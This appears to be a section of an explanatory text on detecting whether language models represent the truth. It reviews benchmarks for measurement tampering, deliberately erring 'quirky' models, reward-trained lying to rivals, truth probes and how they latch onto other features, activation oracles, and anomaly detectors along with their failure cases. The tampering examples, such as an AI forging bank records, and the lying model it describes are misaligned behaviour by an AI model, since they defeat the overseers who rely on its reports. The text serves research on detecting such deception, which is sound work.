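*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds directly on the SmartVault and introduces four text data sets. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden truth. In *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the truth. In *untrusted* examples, the measurements can all be positive when the truth is negative, which the paper calls a *fake positive*.

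A language model is first trained to predict the measurements, including faked ones, so it initially learns the equivalent of the relation that runs through the labeller. The task is then to turn it into a classifier for the truth without true labels for the untrusted examples. Roger and colleagues score the result by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

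| Data set | What the measurements check | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The shine, hardness and printed contents of a "vault" in a short program | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and rewritten functions satisfy all three checks |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would conclude from three checks on a company's profit | An AI forges the bank's website and the transaction records |
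| Text properties | Three features that an edit adds to a text if a certain condition holds | The condition fails, but other edits add similar features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A function meant to add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses two equal numbers |

In the diamond data, 20,000 of the 25,000 training programs are untrusted, and a tenth of those are fake positives.

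The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on the trusted examples and hope that it generalises to the truth. Roger and colleagues compared this with several other techniques. One trains a probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradict each other, on the assumption that these involve something like tampering, and then applies the probe to examples whose measurements agree. Another looks for positive examples that seem unlike the trusted ones. A third removes the direction in the activations that separates positive from negative measurements, as in concept erasure, then trains a probe on what remains of the trusted examples' activations.

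On the diamonds, four techniques beat the simple approaches. In their summary table, Roger and colleagues place these four close to a model trained on the true answers, but in their discussion they place them far below it. On the stories, the three techniques above improved on the simple approaches but stayed well short of the ceiling, and some probes trained on trusted stories ranked fake positives above real ones. On the text properties, the search for contradictory measurements did best but again did not come near the ceiling. On the programs, the simple approaches worked better than the new ones.

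A good score on this benchmark means a technique can separate real from faked success without true labels for the difficult cases, which is much of what the designers of the strawberry learner want. But AUROC measures only how well the technique ranks cases, so the designers would still need checked cases to choose a cut-off. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data, and it may contain patterns that tampering by a real AI would lack. The technique that did best on two of the data sets depends on measurements that sometimes contradict each other, but the running example has only one labeller.

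### Models that err for Bob

A second benchmark is closer to the plastic strawberries because its errors are plain mistakes rather than tampering. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence contradicts another, it checks only for words such as "not" and "never".

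Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the activations, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates a situation in which designers can check simple cases and must rely on the probe for the rest. The score is the performance gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but with AUROC instead of accuracy. The floor of 0.53 comes from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 comes from probes trained on the truth. The best method reached 0.79, about 75 per cent of the gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89 per cent.

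These models therefore still represented the right answer while giving Bob's. But the results varied a good deal between subjects, and on science questions the best method recovered only 40 per cent of the gap. Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output.

The quirky models also had an advantage that the strawberry learner lacks. Their training data included thousands of correct answers in Alice's name, which rewarded them for distinguishing the truth from Bob's errors. A learner trained on one person's labels may never have had to make that distinction. A successful probe on a quirky model is therefore good evidence about learners that represent the truth but output something else, but it is not evidence that a given learner represents the truth.

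### When a probe can't tell truth from the expected answer

Mallen and colleagues noticed an ambiguity in their method. On Alice's questions, "the correct answer" and "the answer the model will give" are the same, so the training data don't determine which one a probe will find. Jayabahu (2026) studied this ambiguity experimentally in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A language model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is asked for it. The model is supposed to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer always match in conversations with allies, so a probe fitted only on those conversations cannot distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

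With rivals the two always differ. If a probe ranks the true bit correctly with probability $a$, it must therefore rank the prescribed answer correctly with probability $1-a$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained a model by reward until it lied to rivals in every test conversation. A last-layer probe fitted on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at predicting the truth in conversations with rivals, which is almost perfectly wrong, because it had in effect learned the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. This second probe had seen about twice as many examples, including some correctly labelled lies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the truth from the prescribed answer. The prompt also states the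 true bit, and the probe may have read a stored copy of it.

Another of Jayabahu's comparisons shows that validation can fail to reveal which relation a probe learned. Two probes on the same model both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on identical trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. As with the quirky models, the failures were mostly in the later layers. In the cases Jayabahu plotted, the probes that failed at the last layer had followed the truth perfectly at some earlier layer.

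The 9,800 scenes that the labeller gets right have the same defect as the conversations with allies. A probe fitted on them might read "strawberry" or "she will accept it", and a perfect score on more scenes of that kind wouldn't show which. Testing the probe on white strawberries and plastic copies together would, because the true answer for these is always the opposite of the labeller's. If the probe gives the true answers, the learner's activations contain the truth about such objects. The test doesn't show whether the learner uses that information for its own answer, a question Jayabahu also leaves aside.

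### Truth probes without labels

If labels cause the trouble, one might try to find the truth without them. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a way to do so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, the researchers append "yes" and "no" in turn and compute the activations for both versions. A probe gives these the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

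$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the useless solution in which both are 0.5. The formula uses no labels, although someone still has to determine which end of the probe's scale means "true".

The weakness is that properties other than truth obey the same rule. For the plastic strawberry, a probe for truth would give "yes" a probability of 0 and "no" a probability of 1, while a probe for User2's opinion would give them 1 and 0. Both probes have zero loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor the probe for truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Levinstein and Herrmann, raises empirical and conceptual objections to such probes.

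Experiments confirm that the ambiguity matters. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and other researchers showed that CCS can sort statements by whether a character in the prompt agrees with them, or even by the presence of irrelevant words. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give this summary in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which reports harder tests on a wider range of methods. They acknowledge that CCS outperformed simply asking the model on ten standard data sets, but argue that those data sets were too easy because they contained no feature more salient to the model than truth.

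Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and gave one of each pair a distracting feature at random, such as a character's approval or extra punctuation. The most conspicuous features reduced performance. With politicians' statements, most methods found the speaker's political leaning more readily than the factual accuracy specified in the prompt. The methods included probes trained on the true answers to easy questions, in the hope that they would also work on hard ones. Training sets with very few false statements also caused problems, so a data set with only 2 per cent plastic strawberries may cause them too. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

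Mallen and colleagues had found something similar with their quirky models. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, and only 15 per cent when they trained it on all the questions, which its design was meant to allow. However, it seldom learned to predict what the model was about to output. When it did well on familiar questions, it usually did well on Bob's too, which is useful when nobody can check the probe directly.

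Newer probes have trouble with characters too. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models play people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers that human reviewers had checked. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie were much less accurate on these, whether they used activations or answer probabilities. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which Cooney attributes partly to having selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

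A high score for a truth probe shows only that the probe separates true from false statements under the conditions of the test. To show that the probe measures truth, the test must also vary everything else the probe might plausibly be measuring. In the strawberry case, the first thing to vary is the labeller's opinion.

### Asking a second model

An *activation oracle* replaces the probe with a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder words in the oracle's prompt and add the activation $v$ that they want to examine to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

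$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle trained on about a million examples. It answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and guessed the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models with secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had trained one to play Taboo, describing a secret word without saying it. On a suite of 20 such models, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. On a suite where the model obeyed a hidden instruction, the oracle was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. It also answered questions about invented people whose details a model had memorised,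 with only the person's name as input, and was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

These are real gains on hard tasks, but an oracle that is usually wrong is useful only for finding hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrong and doesn't indicate when its answers are uncertain.

An oracle could also answer correctly by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, as *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) points out. On some earlier tests, a language model that saw only the text matched or outperformed the methods that read activations. The Taboo tests avoid this problem because the secret word is nowhere in the prompt. The problem would remain in a test on the strawberry learner, because an oracle that recognised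 a plastic strawberry might have rebuilt the picture from the activations and made its own judgement. Its answer would then not show which relation the learner follows.

The oracle is also a reporter in the SmartVault sense, because it is trained on questions whose answers people already have, including whether statements are true. If the people who supplied those answers made learnable errors, the oracle could learn either of the same two relations as the learner it examines. Designers would have to test the oracle too, on cases where the two relations are known to give different answers.

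### Answers reached in an unusual way

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* tries to avoid the question of what the activations mean. The designers collect a trusted set of cases on which the model behaves normally, and flag any later case where it seems to reach its answer by a different internal route. Mallen and colleagues did this by describing each case with a list $x$ of probe outputs, one for each layer, and measuring how far it lay from the trusted cases:

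$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the trusted average and $\Sigma$ describes how the trusted cases vary. They used Alice's easy questions as the trusted set. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average, and the detector needed no examples of Bob's errors.

Part of that success came from the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, observed that a detector could flag a prompt just because it didn't mention Alice. They used 16 names for each role instead of one, with different names in the trusted set and the test. Detection became harder on almost every subject. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for addition was still 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other. For judging whether a review was positive, it was 0.49 and 0.53, about the same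 as guessing, even though both models had learned Bob's errors on that task. No detector worked across all models and subjects.

Running several detectors at once helps less than it might seem. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the results of detectors that used activations in different ways. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer had a lower correlation with these, 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

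*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines "the same route" differently. It uses influence functions, which measure how much two cases depend on the same parameters of the network, and treats a case as suspect if it shares little with any trusted case.

Whatever definition is used, the method can catch the strawberry learner's mistakes only if the learner processes plastic copies differently from real strawberries. A learner that recognises plastic copies but accepts them because the labeller does would probably reach "yes" by an unusual route. But one that learned "red and strawberry-shaped" accepts real and plastic strawberries by the same route, so the method finds no anomaly. A white strawberry might also be correctly flagged as unusual and still be a strawberry. An alarm is therefore only a reason to check the example, and the absence of one doesn't establish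 that the learner fits the direct relation.

Inspecting the objects that a detector flags can be worth the effort. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for separating the 5,000 real and 200 plastic strawberries that the learner accepts, and its scores for each group are normally distributed with the same spread. A cut-off that flags 5 per cent of the real strawberries would also flag about 75 per cent of the plastic ones. Someone who picked up the 400 flagged objects would find about 150 plastic strawberries, compared with about 15 in a random 400.
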